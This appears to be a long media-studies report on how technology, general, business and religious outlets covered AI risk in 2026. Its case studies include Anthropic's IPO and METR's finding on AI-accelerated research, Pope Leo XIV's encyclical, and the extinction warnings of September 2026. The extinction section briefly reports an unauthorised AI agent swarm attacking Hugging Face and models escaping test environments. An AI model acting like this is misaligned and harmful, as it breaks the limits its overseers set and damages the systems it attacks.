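| Public discourse and false information | 113 | False information, 57.5% |
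| China and international competition | 112 | Surveillance, and cybercrime and cyberwar, 55.4% each |
| Weapons | 110 | Bias, 55.5% |
| Healthcare | 101 | Surveillance, 40.6% |
| Games | 100 | Cybercrime and cyberwar, 14.0% |
| Automation of labour | 93 | Bias, 39.8% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 77 | Cybercrime and cyberwar, 23.4% |

Articles about new technology mentioned these risks less often than articles about its use did. Nguyen and Hekman suggest that people can't foresee much of the harm until a product reaches the public. If they are right, a publication that specialises in new inventions will tend to report fewer dangers because it covers products early.

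Some of the strongest links in the table result partly from the method, which uses some of the same words to group articles and to detect risks. "Privacy" helps define the governance group and also signals surveillance, which came up in 59.5% of the governance articles. "Fake" and "news" help define the group on public discourse, and "fake news" signals false information. The 55.5% figure for bias in articles about weapons may also be too high, because "discrimination" counts as a sign of bias but can mean telling soldiers from civilians in debates about autonomous weapons.

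The study's four data risks don't include extinction or loss of control, and lost jobs appear only as a topic. The study therefore can't show whether *Wired* wrote more about the most severe risks than *The New York Times* did. It also doesn't break down the frames or the four risks by outlet.

Nguyen and Hekman compared the tone of the four outlets using a program that scored each article by how closely its vocabulary resembled lists of positive and negative words. *Gizmodo* had the highest average, at 0.32, followed by *Wired* at 0.08, *The Guardian* at −0.02 and *The New York Times* at −0.15. The technology titles were therefore slightly more positive, though *Wired* was closer to *The Guardian* than to *Gizmodo*. The published statistics imply that the outlet accounts for only about 3.5% of the variation in tone between articles, so knowing where an article appeared would hardly help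 anyone guess its tone. Zai and colleagues also give good reason to doubt that software measures tone reliably.

Nguyen and Hekman suggest that politics might explain the gap. Both newspapers lean left, which might make them harder on technology companies, and centre-right newspapers might not differ from the technology titles in the same way. The mix of subjects could matter too, since a film review or a gadget test gives a writer less reason to be pessimistic.

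The technology titles and the newspapers also shared some writers. A few of the 1,098 people who wrote the articles were extremely productive. Cade Metz wrote close to 200, some for *Wired* and some for *The New York Times*, and other reporters also wrote for more than one of the three American titles. *The Guardian* mostly had its own specialists. People who read only *The New York Times* and people who read only *Wired* could therefore have learned about AI from the same reporter, which weakens the idea that each kind of outlet covers its own part of the subject.

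### Little research on the financial press

It is unclear whether the small difference in tone persisted after ChatGPT arrived. *How news media frame data risks in their coverage* (Nguyen, 2023) focuses on harms such as privacy invasion and algorithmic discrimination. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) lists studies of British headlines, of the launch of ChatGPT in five Spanish newspapers, and of AI risks in the press of Belgium, France, Portugal and Spain. Such studies add evidence from more countries but don't update the comparison with *Wired* and *Gizmodo*.

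The financial press is a larger gap in the counts. *The Wall Street Journal* is the only business title with its own figures, and those predate ChatGPT. Vicsek and colleagues found it more favourable to AI than two general newspapers. There are no comparable figures for the *Financial Times*, Bloomberg or the national business dailies. Claims about what business readers learn about AI risk therefore rest on individual examples, which are much weaker evidence than a count.

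### What a risk means to each readership

Business readers want to know how a danger will affect a company's revenue, legal liability and share price. In June 2026, for instance, the US Department of War announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off the models of Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The two had clashed over military use of Claude. *Fortune* (2026) quoted an analyst who saw the episode as a "regulatory risk" that anyone investing in AI companies should have expected. Investors mainly need to know whether the company will lose customers, though how far an army should rely on AI is also a moral and political question.

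Business reporters can treat even extinction as a risk to investors. In September 2026, after a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning, the business desk of the news site Semafor considered how the company's lawyers would describe the danger to investors. A company that sells shares to the American public has to list its risk factors, meaning anything that might make the investment lose value. In Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), the writers admit that they "aren't tech experts" and try drafting the risk factor themselves.

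Share prices are a poor measure of catastrophic risks. Suppose an investor owns $1,000 of shares in an AI company and sees a 1% chance that fraud will bankrupt it and a 1% chance that its technology will end civilisation. Each possibility takes $10 off the expected value of the shares, because shareholders can't lose more than they put in. A reporter who gives the risk to civilisation one sentence in a story about valuation may therefore serve readers well as investors but give them very little of what they need as citizens.

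Technology readers want to know what a system does, how it works and how it fails. A model that breaks out of a test environment interests them even before anyone knows what the consequences will be. Failures that somebody can demonstrate appeal to these readers. Slower harms, such as a gradual loss of jobs, probably appeal to them less because there is no single malfunction to examine.

### Anthropic in November 2026

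In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, released a new model and declared that it had met one of its own safety thresholds. The same month, an outside group published evidence that AI was speeding up the company's research. These events are useful for comparing coverage because they mattered to investors, engineers and people worried about losing control of AI. Because the case was hand-picked, it can illustrate how coverage differs but not how often.

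The evidence about research came first, on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

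If the pace has doubled, progress that used to take a year takes six months. The estimate is rough. Depending on how METR's team analysed the benchmarks, the pace had risen by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, so a year's progress would take between four and eleven months. When they included models from other companies, the factor fell to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, which real work often lacks. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

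Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. While preparing to sell shares, the company had to file a document called an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and keep it up to date. In the first amendment to that document, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold.

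In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, Zinner (2026) explains that Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the technical document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it didn't think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

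The date when Anthropic met the early warning threshold is open to dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then, almost four months before the company told investors it had done so.

### The stock market listing

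Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. That morning, *Anthropic set to begin trading any moment* (Nolan, 2026) reported in *Fortune* the price of $83 a share, the strong demand and the recent resignation of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Nolan presented the listing as a test of investors' faith in the AI boom. The dangers in the article are financial: awkward questions about Anthropic's ties to Nvidia, or a weak debut that investors would read as the peak of a bubble. In *Anthropic's blockbuster IPO raises the stakes for its enterprise AI business*, published the same day in a newsletter for finance chiefs, Estrada (2026) asked whether the company could turn demand into sustainable growth.

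The Associated Press supplies stories to general newspapers. One of its stories on the listing, The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), is built around numbers. Its readers learned that the sale raised $81 billion, that the company was worth about $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, and that a trillion dollar bills laid end to end would reach past the sun. It mentions the dangers of AI in only one clause, about growing public unease. The agency's main story, KSL's *Anthropic surges after biggest IPO on record*, refers in its headline to fears that AI is "running amok" and in its first sentence to threats to lives and livelihoods. It then covers $6.2 billion of debt, about $900 billion of spending commitments and the chance of new regulation.

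A third Associated Press story, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026), gave readers a very different account. It profiled Anthropic as a company that warns of catastrophe from AI and builds it anyway. The story reported METR's finding, the resignation of the researcher Jacob Coxon, and the 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, which include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

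In the technology press, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026), published on the website Futurism, is mostly about the share price. It could have run in a business magazine, except for a paragraph on the warning about existential risk. The table shows which facts each report included.

| Fact | Nolan (business) | The Straits Times (general) | Huamani (general) | Tangermann (technology) |
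|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's market value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The resignation at Nvidia | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The warning of existential risk in the filing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The researcher's resignation over safety | No | No | Yes | No |
| METR's finding | No | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's statement that it had met its threshold | No | No | No | No |
| The release of Claude Mythos 5.2 | No | No | No | No |

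None of the four reports mentions the threshold, though Anthropic had announced it nine days earlier in a document written for investors. The threshold is relevant even to readers interested only in the company's finances, because a company that takes its own safety policy seriously may have to spend more on safeguards or delay a product.

Other reporters did look for safety text in the filings. In the first amendment, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet the threshold. On 2 November, *Fortune*'s headline on the amendment was about slowing growth and a jump in costs, while *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) led with the threshold. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps to build better AI. Hunt's article is a rewrite of a story by the technology site TechCrunch, so it is only indirect evidence of what TechCrunch emphasised. *Anthropic swings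 to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the same filing in the trade publication PPC Land, included both the loss and the new safety text in its summary. On the day of the second amendment, *Fortune* led its coverage with the valuation, in *Anthropic's lower-than-expected IPO valuation might not top SpaceX* (Forlini, 2026).

Readers who did hear about METR's estimate got a simple version. Huamani wrote that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely because of AI. This is a fair summary of the central estimate, but it omits the range from 1.1 to 2.9, the restriction to well-defined tasks and the redactions. A reader could end up more confident in the figure than METR's researchers are.

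### The same facts, read differently

Reporters who covered the same passage of the filing also disagreed about how alarming it was. Tangermann called the warning of existential risk a "striking admission", and Huamani called the length of the risk section unusual. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a newsletter post for readers who follow AI closely, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic mentioned existential risk too briefly, treated the problem of keeping AI under control as routine, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Readers who saw only one of these articles would have got only one of two comparisons. The warning is extraordinary compared with an ordinary company's filing, but it may well be mild compared with what Anthropic's leaders have said elsewhere.

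The specialist safety newsletter also gave its readers a fuller picture of the finances than the technology site did. Tangermann reported that Anthropic had lost $42 billion in the previous year and was "nowhere near profitable". Mowshowitz, looking at 2026, argued that the business was profitable, with $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half of the year, and that a reported loss of about $80 billion came from accounting rules that apply when a company's shares rise in value. Rijo's figures fall between the two, with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third.

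According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that using AI to build better AI was the core of its business plan, and that the company would fall behind its rivals without it. A shareholder could take METR's estimate of the acceleration as a sign that the plan is working, while someone worried about loss of control could conclude that people have less time to make these systems safe. A business reporter who covers the acceleration only as a source of growth reports it accurately but omits why METR was studying it.

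Business readers did see some coverage of AI risk. Beside Nolan's article, *Fortune* displayed its three most popular stories of the day, and two of the headlines were about "rogue AI" attacking bank accounts and airline tickets and about chatbots that had helped plan terrorist attacks. These are severe risks, and companies can also measure attacks on banks and airlines in lost revenue. By contrast, two weeks later *Fortune* published *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026), a commentary by the head of a company that builds on Claude. Terrats set aside human extinction in half a sentence and warned of an "extinction event" for venture capital firms.

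In this example, the type of story mattered at least as much as the type of outlet. The Associated Press published three stories about the listing within about a day, but of the two in the table, only the profile included METR's finding. AP (2026) had covered that finding in a separate story two weeks earlier, reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Newspapers choose which of these stories to print, and one website ran the profile, with its warnings of catastrophe, under "Money & Business". Someone who read only the business pages could therefore learn about the acceleration, while someone who read only general news could miss it.

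## What religious outlets report

None of the article counts described so far gives separate figures for religious outlets, so for them, as for most of the business press, the only evidence is individual articles. On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), his first encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of document a pope can issue. Religious and general newsrooms reported on this long text about AI on the same day, so their stories can be compared closely, and the differences come mostly from reporters' and editors' choices.

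### Who owns religious news

Church leaders control some religious outlets directly. Catholic News Service is the news agency of the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, and the conference's general secretary appointed its current editor in chief, according to *U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops Announces New Staff Changes*. The agency closed its American operations in 2022 but kept a bureau in Rome, according to The Catholic University of America's account of the agency's archive. OSV News, a wire service run by the publisher Our Sunday Visitor, took over the American work.

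Other outlets serve a denomination without belonging to its hierarchy. The *National Catholic Reporter* is an independent newspaper, and private donors pay for part of its Rome bureau. An outlet outside the bishops' control can still take its editorial line from church teaching. *‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (Brockhaus, 2026), a report on the encyclical, appeared in the *National Catholic Register*, which belongs to EWTN News. EWTN News describes itself as "dedicated to reporting the truth in light of the Gospel and the Catholic Church".

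Religion News Service, an independent non-profit wire service, reports on all faiths for a general audience. It is free to read and funded partly by donations. The Associated Press, also a wire service, covers religion with some outside funding. General outlets reprint stories from both.

### What the encyclical argues

*Magnifica Humanitas* is about 43,000 words long, and almost half of it retraces Catholic social teaching, the church's tradition of applying moral principles to economic and political life. The modern form of that tradition began in 1891, when Pope Leo XIII issued an encyclical on workers' rights during the Industrial Revolution. The current pope treats AI as a similar upheaval.

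Leo argues that higher profits can't justify choices that "systematically sacrifice jobs", because a person is an end and not a means. He also writes of "new forms of slavery". The *National Catholic Reporter*'s main story, which its sister site Global Sisters Report (2026) carried, explains that this phrase refers to the work of people who label data, moderate content and extract rare minerals for the AI industry, often for very low pay.

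On war, he rules out leaving lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to AI, and he wants a clear chain of responsibility so that nobody can blame the machine. He also calls the church's "just war" theory, which sets conditions for using force, "outdated".

Pope Leo XIV worries about concentrated power throughout his encyclical. He writes that AI tends to strengthen those who already have money, expertise and data. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) picks out a passage that seems to refer to companies such as Anthropic, which gives its models a written set of values. Leo objects that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people decide what counts as moral.

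The pope wants AI regulated but doesn't think regulation is enough. *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, Associated Press, 2026) quotes his call for "robust legal frameworks" and independent oversight. He defends adopting AI more slowly at times. He also says AI must be "disarmed", meaning that people should stop treating it as a weapon in a military and commercial contest for dominance.

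The encyclical also attacks transhumanism, the movement to extend human abilities beyond their biological limits. Leo argues that illness, old age and other limits often lead people to compassion and generosity. He warns that once people regard a human being as something to improve on or surpass, they will more easily accept that some lives are worth less than others.

Religion News Service, the Associated Press, the *National Catholic Reporter*, Catholic News Service and the news site Axios did not report any warning from the pope about human extinction or unstoppable AI systems. The closest passage is about preventing technology from "dominating humanity", but it concerns competition between the people who build and use AI. At the launch, the head of the Vatican's doctrinal office criticised philosophies that hold that humanity has reached its "expiration date" and should be replaced. His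 concern was what some people want, rather than an accidental loss of control. Judging by these reports, existential risk was not among the encyclical's main subjects, though the full headline of Crux's *In the AI revolution, Leo XIV wants a third way* (2026) alludes to killer machines by placing the pope between the films *Terminator* and *Wall-E*.

### Five reports on the same text

The five outlets opened their stories quite differently. Catholic News Service's *Pope urges humanity to build a civilization of love* (2026) began with a choice every person has to make between standing by, building a new Tower of Babel and building a "civilization of love". In the biblical story, people set out to build a tower up to heaven, and God scatters them. The article then turned to doctrine, reporting the statement on just war and an apology for the church's slowness in condemning slavery.

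Religion News Service opened with an attack on the power of "Big Tech", while Winfield and colleagues opened with the call for regulation. The *National Catholic Reporter* began with the "frantic pace" of technology and covered more of the document than the others did, including trade unions, children's phones and the faults of gross domestic product as a measure of progress. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) opened with Babel, then listed five dangers: weaker judgement, simulated affection, inequality, disinformation and easier war.

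The table shows which themes each story included. Catholic News Service wrote separate stories about the text and the launch, and the table covers only the one about the text.

| Theme | Catholic News Service | National Catholic Reporter | Religion News Service | Winfield and colleagues (AP) | Axios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in war | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who holds power over AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
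| Protecting jobs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chatbots in place of human company | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The Tower of Babel | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Transhumanism | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Just war" theory outdated | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The apology over slavery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

No theme neatly separates the religious outlets from the general ones. The bishops' agency and Axios both used the biblical image of Babel in their first sentence, while the *National Catholic Reporter* left it out. The Associated Press reported the statement on just war, a change in Catholic teaching, but Religion News Service did not. Transhumanism is the closest to a distinctly religious theme, because only religious outlets mentioned it, but one of the three left it out. Some of the gaps are also due to length. The Axios item is a fraction of the length of the *National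 Catholic Reporter*'s story, and Religion News Service said it would update its story.

The stories differ more in the remedies they stress. A reader of the Associated Press story would conclude that governments need to write rules, and that this will bring the pope into conflict with the Trump administration. The Catholic News Service story covers regulation briefly, and most of its advice is for the reader: choose which city to build, speak less aggressively, take the side of victims, and keep talking to opponents. Both stories accurately report what Leo wrote. In Entman's terms, they present the same problem but differ in whom they make responsible for solving it.

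Ownership seems to have affected how outlets reported the church's past. Catholic News Service, which the bishops control, described the apology over slavery as an apology for the church's long delay in condemning it and long tolerance of it. Winfield and colleagues and the *National Catholic Reporter* added that popes had explicitly authorised European rulers to enslave people, which is much worse than delay. Religion News Service, which no church owns, also left this out and mentioned only the delay, so a reporter's limited space may explain the omission as much as ownership does.

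The bishops' agency also relied most heavily on official sources. Its story on the encyclical quoted the pope and nobody from outside the text, and its story on the launch quoted only people who spoke at the event. The *National Catholic Reporter* used an unnamed Vatican source and noted that Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, had questioned Leo's understanding of just war. Religion News Service said Anthropic, whose co-founder Christopher Olah spoke at the launch, had been trying to "brand itself" as ethical. The Associated Press reported that some people had criticised the Vatican for inviting the company. But none of the five stories quoted anyone who disagreed with the encyclical's argument about AI. The three experts in the Axios item all work at Catholic universities.

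Catholic News Service, the bishops' agency, gave the clearest hint of a technical safety problem. In its story about the launch, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, Olah describes aspects of advanced AI systems as "mysterious, even unsettling" and says researchers keep discovering behaviour they don't fully understand. The other outlets that quoted Olah chose remarks about commercial pressure, lost jobs and the need for outside critics.

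Editors elsewhere changed the emphasis again with their headlines. Michigan Public, a public radio station, ran the Religion News Service story online as *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026), which names the technology industry rather than the humanity that AI should serve. The Philadelphia Inquirer, a general newspaper, sounded more religious than the religious wire service with *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026). Catholic papers varied too. Brockhaus's story in the *Register* had a headline about an "anti-human vision", while the Catholic News Herald in western North Carolina led with the danger of an AI future that excludes God, which none of the five stories in the table put first.

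### The complaint about "the AI encyclical"

Some Catholics thought that reporters had made the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* sound narrower than it is. In June, O'Brien (2026) complained in the Australian Catholic publication *The Record* that the international press had "lined up" to call it "the AI encyclical". At the launch, Cardinal Michael Czerny had told CBS News that it was about "the human condition during the time of AI". A Vatican source had already made the same point to the *National Catholic Reporter*, saying that Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical *Laudato Si'* wasn't a climate change encyclical either.

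The label "AI encyclical" was just as common in the Catholic press. *In AI encyclical, Pope Leo moves church’s needle on slavery, just war* (McLellan, 2026), in the *National Catholic Reporter*, and *Why Pope Leo’s A.I. encyclical is resonating with tech leaders* (2026), in *America Magazine*, both use it. Reporters had some reason to, because the encyclical's subtitle mentions artificial intelligence and Leo had called AI the biggest challenge facing humanity. But O'Brien is right that the label hides a lot, because readers could hardly guess from it that half the document covers the history of Catholic social teaching.

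The label also complicates counting articles. McLellan's story has "AI" in its headline, but much of it is about church teachings on slavery and war, which the church had argued over long before computers. O'Brien also disputes that the encyclical is pessimistic or hostile to technology. He describes its dominant tone as hope, which word-scoring software could easily miss.

Follow-up stories in religious outlets covered some harms that the first reports had left out. The National Catholic Reporter (2026), which has long covered the abuse crisis, collected reactions a day later. A theologian who studies sexual abuse by clergy said the text's discussion of manipulated images could lead to a new church law against possessing AI-made images of child abuse.

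### Chatbots in the church

Away from the Vatican, much religious reporting on AI is about churches' own use of it. *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI*, a wire story that the evangelical magazine *Christianity Today* ran in April 2026, described American Protestants as having mixed views. Mbah's *Many churches lack AI policies despite widespread support among pastors, study finds*, published in *Christian Today* in November, covered the lack of rules. The risk in this coverage is that a minister will use a chatbot badly, or that a worshipper will turn to one instead of the minister.

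Readers could get very different ideas of how common AI use is among pastors. Hallowell (2025) reported in *Majority of Pastors Use Artificial Intelligence in Sermon Prep*, on the Christian site Faithwire, that 61% of pastors used AI weekly or daily. That figure covers any regular use, not only sermons, and it comes from groups that promote AI to churches. Deseret News (2025), a general newspaper owned by the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, used the same figure in a story about churches "embracing AI". It added that nearly 90% of the faith leaders surveyed supported using AI in some form of ministry.

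A larger survey gives the opposite impression. Studying Congregations' *Where AI Meets the Holy Spirit* (2026) reports a survey that asked more than 7,400 leaders of American congregations how often their congregation used generative AI. Of the roughly 6,000 who answered, about two in three said never. Among congregations with 50 or fewer worshippers, 79% never used it, compared with 24% of those with more than 250. The two surveys asked different questions, and a pastor can use a chatbot privately in a church that doesn't officially use one. The Washington Times (2026) reported on a third survey, by the evangelical research firm Barna, which found that 50% of pastors used AI to brainstorm and 24% used it to write or edit sermons, twice the share in 2024. Most pastors may therefore use AI, but most don't use it to write sermons.

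Religious writers have a distinctive objection to AI sermons. In *Should AI be used in sermons?* (2026), a British feature published by Evangelicals Now in November, James Burnett, the principal of Belfast School of Theology, argues that God speaks through flawed people. He thinks a chatbot's sermon may be eloquent, but that the Holy Spirit is absent from it. This objection applies however well the chatbot works.

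Theological objections to AI may be more common among theologians than among churchgoers. When Studying Congregations looked at what a smaller group of leaders wrote in their own words, theological objections were the rarest reason for avoiding AI, and environmental and ethical concerns came up many times as often. This is a loose comparison because it compares British college leaders with American congregations. Still, it suggests that religious readers don't simply take their worries about AI from articles about the Holy Spirit. The environmental worry is unlikely to come from general news up to 2024, which seldom mentioned the subject, but it could come from more recent coverage of data centres.

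Writers for other communities have also taken up the question of spiritual authority. *Survey* (Boulware, 2026), written in June for Word in Black, a group of Black news publishers, covered Americans who trust AI as much as a pastor and what that means for the Black Church. *They look like religious teachers. But they’re AI* (Anis, 2026), an August story for Religion News Service, covered AI-generated preachers and touched on Buddhism, Hinduism, Islam and Judaism. A Hindu monk told Anis that AI might help with information and training but "can't actually transmit spirituality". *America*, a Catholic magazine, also ran the story. Because the story is a wire service's reporting, it is little evidence of what Jewish or Muslim newspapers print for their own readers.

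Some of the discussion happens in meetings closed to reporters. *Closed-door meetings and chatbot sermons* (Pho, 2026), published by the local news site Mission Local, reports that San Francisco clergy held one such meeting about AI at a university in October.

### Sermons in *The Wall Street Journal*

*The Wall Street Journal* has covered both pastors who use AI to write sermons and pastors who preach about AI. The Deacon's Bench, a religious blog, reproduces the opening of the paper's July 2026 story on sermon writing. In it, Darrell Stetler II, a Methodist pastor in Oklahoma City, works on a sermon with ChatGPT on one of his screens about 20 hours before he is due to preach. NextDraft's *Bottom of the News* quotes the headline, which refers to pastors who "grapple with where to draw the line".

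The later story, *AI Has a God Problem Stretching From the Vatican* (Higgins, 11 October 2026), opens with Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina. He preached on the Book of Revelation to his congregation of about 150 and told them that "AI wants to be God". Hutchinson said that in roughly 50 years of preaching, he had not heard as much anxiety about anything else, including wars and the economy.

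Higgins presents such sermons as a problem for the industry. The subheading calls them "a new political risk for the creators of the technology", and Higgins opens by warning that OpenAI and Anthropic could lose the goodwill of many Americans, some of whom already resent data centres in their towns. Semafor listed extinction among risks to investors, and the *Journal* similarly treats prophecy as a risk to AI companies. Its readers learn that Baptists are worried and why this matters to those companies, but a story about political risk can leave open whether the worry is justified.

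### Dignity, Babel, idols and the end times

The theme of human dignity covers the widest range of harms. Leo starts from the claim that a person's worth doesn't depend on ability, wealth or position. If so, a machine that outperforms people doesn't reduce their worth, but an employer or official who treats them as data does. The same principle applies to a worker who loses a job, a data labeller on poverty wages and a credit applicant rejected by an algorithm. Most of these are AI ethics concerns. Dignity gives less guidance on whether a safeguard against cyberattacks works, or how to test a model that behaves well only when someone is watching.

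The Babel story supports several readings. The Catholic News Herald described the builders' sin as leaving out God, while Axios used the tower to represent concentrated power and weakened truth. Leo contrasts it with Nehemiah's reconstruction of Jerusalem, in which families and communities all take part. In each version the danger comes from the builders' ambition, and the remedy is to build humbly or together. The image fits a race between companies very well, but it is less suited to accidents in which a system goes wrong even though its developers were modest and careful.

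Idolatry means treating something people have made as if it were a god. Hutchinson's warning fits this theme, as does a remark by the theologian Anna Rowlands, who said at the launch that the encyclical challenges the idea that AI can "save" humanity. The theme helps audiences notice misplaced trust in chatbots or in the people who sell them, but it can also make a risk look like a matter of faith. Woodward (2026), in *Building God, Fearing Doom*, introduces a Religion News Service podcast on "the belief systems shaping the AI race", with those who expect catastrophe as one group of believers and those who want faster progress as another. A listener would learn that some people fear extinction and where that fear is popular. But people can hold a belief with religious intensity and still be right, so describing the believers doesn't help listeners judge the danger.

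People who connect AI to the end times take catastrophe seriously but attribute it to a different cause. A safety researcher who warns of extinction usually wants something done, such as tests, laws or a slower pace. A preacher giving a sermon on Revelation can cite the same warning as evidence that the Bible was right, and Hutchinson told Higgins that people respond this way when they see others predicting doom. Someone who believes that scripture foretold the disaster may see little point in a new regulator. But another person Higgins quotes expects frightened congregations to become politically active, because churches are good at helping people speak up for their communities.

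## The extinction warnings of September 2026, followed across outlets

Extinction was a small part of AI coverage up to October 2024, but for about two weeks in September 2026 it was a leading story on American television, in *The Wall Street Journal*, on technology sites and in Christian publications. These outlets all started from the same few posts and statements, so we can trace individual facts from one outlet to the next.

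### From a resignation to a "hoax"

In July, a swarm of AI agents acting without anyone's authorisation had attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for building AI.

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a new model learns from vast amounts of data. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, quotes much of the announcement. Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and keeps improving itself. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the danger but thought they had to build superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He suggested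 that the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied within hours that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account.

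paddo lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among those who replied, which makes the sequence neater than it was. Pachocki's call for "extreme caution" came from a blog post two days before Coxon resigned, according to *The Wall Street Journal*'s first story on the resignation, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for a slower AI race. According to Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the idea. The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. They agreed more about the danger than about the remedy, because Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

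President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needs is a president with a high IQ, according to the anchor David Muir in an ABC broadcast of 15 September. Fox News' *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026) quotes the broadcast.

### Why this resignation spread

Similar warnings from people at least as senior as Coxon had drawn far less attention. Lichtenberg (2026) compares view counts in the *Fortune* article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Jan Leike's May 2024 post about leaving OpenAI over safety drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 post about leaving Anthropic drew roughly 1 million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, and paddo recorded 169 million on 13 September.

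Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public was readier to listen. A majority had come to oppose data centres earlier in the year, so many people already resented the industry when a warning came from inside it. paddo gives more credit to the colleagues who replied, since a departing employee's claim carries more weight once the person in charge of the research confirms it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) likewise describes the warning as "vastly more explosive" after Hubinger's reply. Coxon's own explanation was the timing and the recent cases of models escaping their test environments.

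Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering explanation, the availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. In a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he had a better case than Leike or Sharma.

A resignation over safety is the kind of strong signal that Kasperson and colleagues described. But Leike and Sharma had also resigned with warnings, and neither caused a similar reaction, so a resignation can't be enough by itself. Coxon's case also involved the July attack, the anger about data centres and the colleagues' replies, and one case isn't enough to separate their effects.

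### Television

On 14 September, co-host Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* by announcing a "Doomsday warning!" from the country's leading AI developers. She asked Josh Tyrangiel of *The Atlantic* how worried viewers should be. He said "Extremely worried" and described the attack on Hugging Face. The next evening, David Muir led ABC's *World News Tonight* with the conflict between Trump and three rival AI companies that agreed on slowing down.

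The lines Fox News quotes from these programmes are about catastrophe and the political fight over it, and none mentions lost jobs or biased systems. But the column's author wanted to show that the networks were frightening people, and so had good reason to pick the most alarming moments.

The networks also differed. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, published by the conservative media-monitoring site NewsBusters, Bonilla (2026) complained about ABC and NBC but thought CBS had let viewers decide for themselves.

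### The business press and the wire story

*The Wall Street Journal* broke the story after an exclusive interview with Coxon. Reporter Amrith Ramkumar opened with a researcher leaving the industry because he feared it would lose control of its own systems, and presented this as a sign of growing concern inside the top companies. He mentioned Anthropic's upcoming share sale, at a hoped-for valuation of $2 trillion, only near the end.

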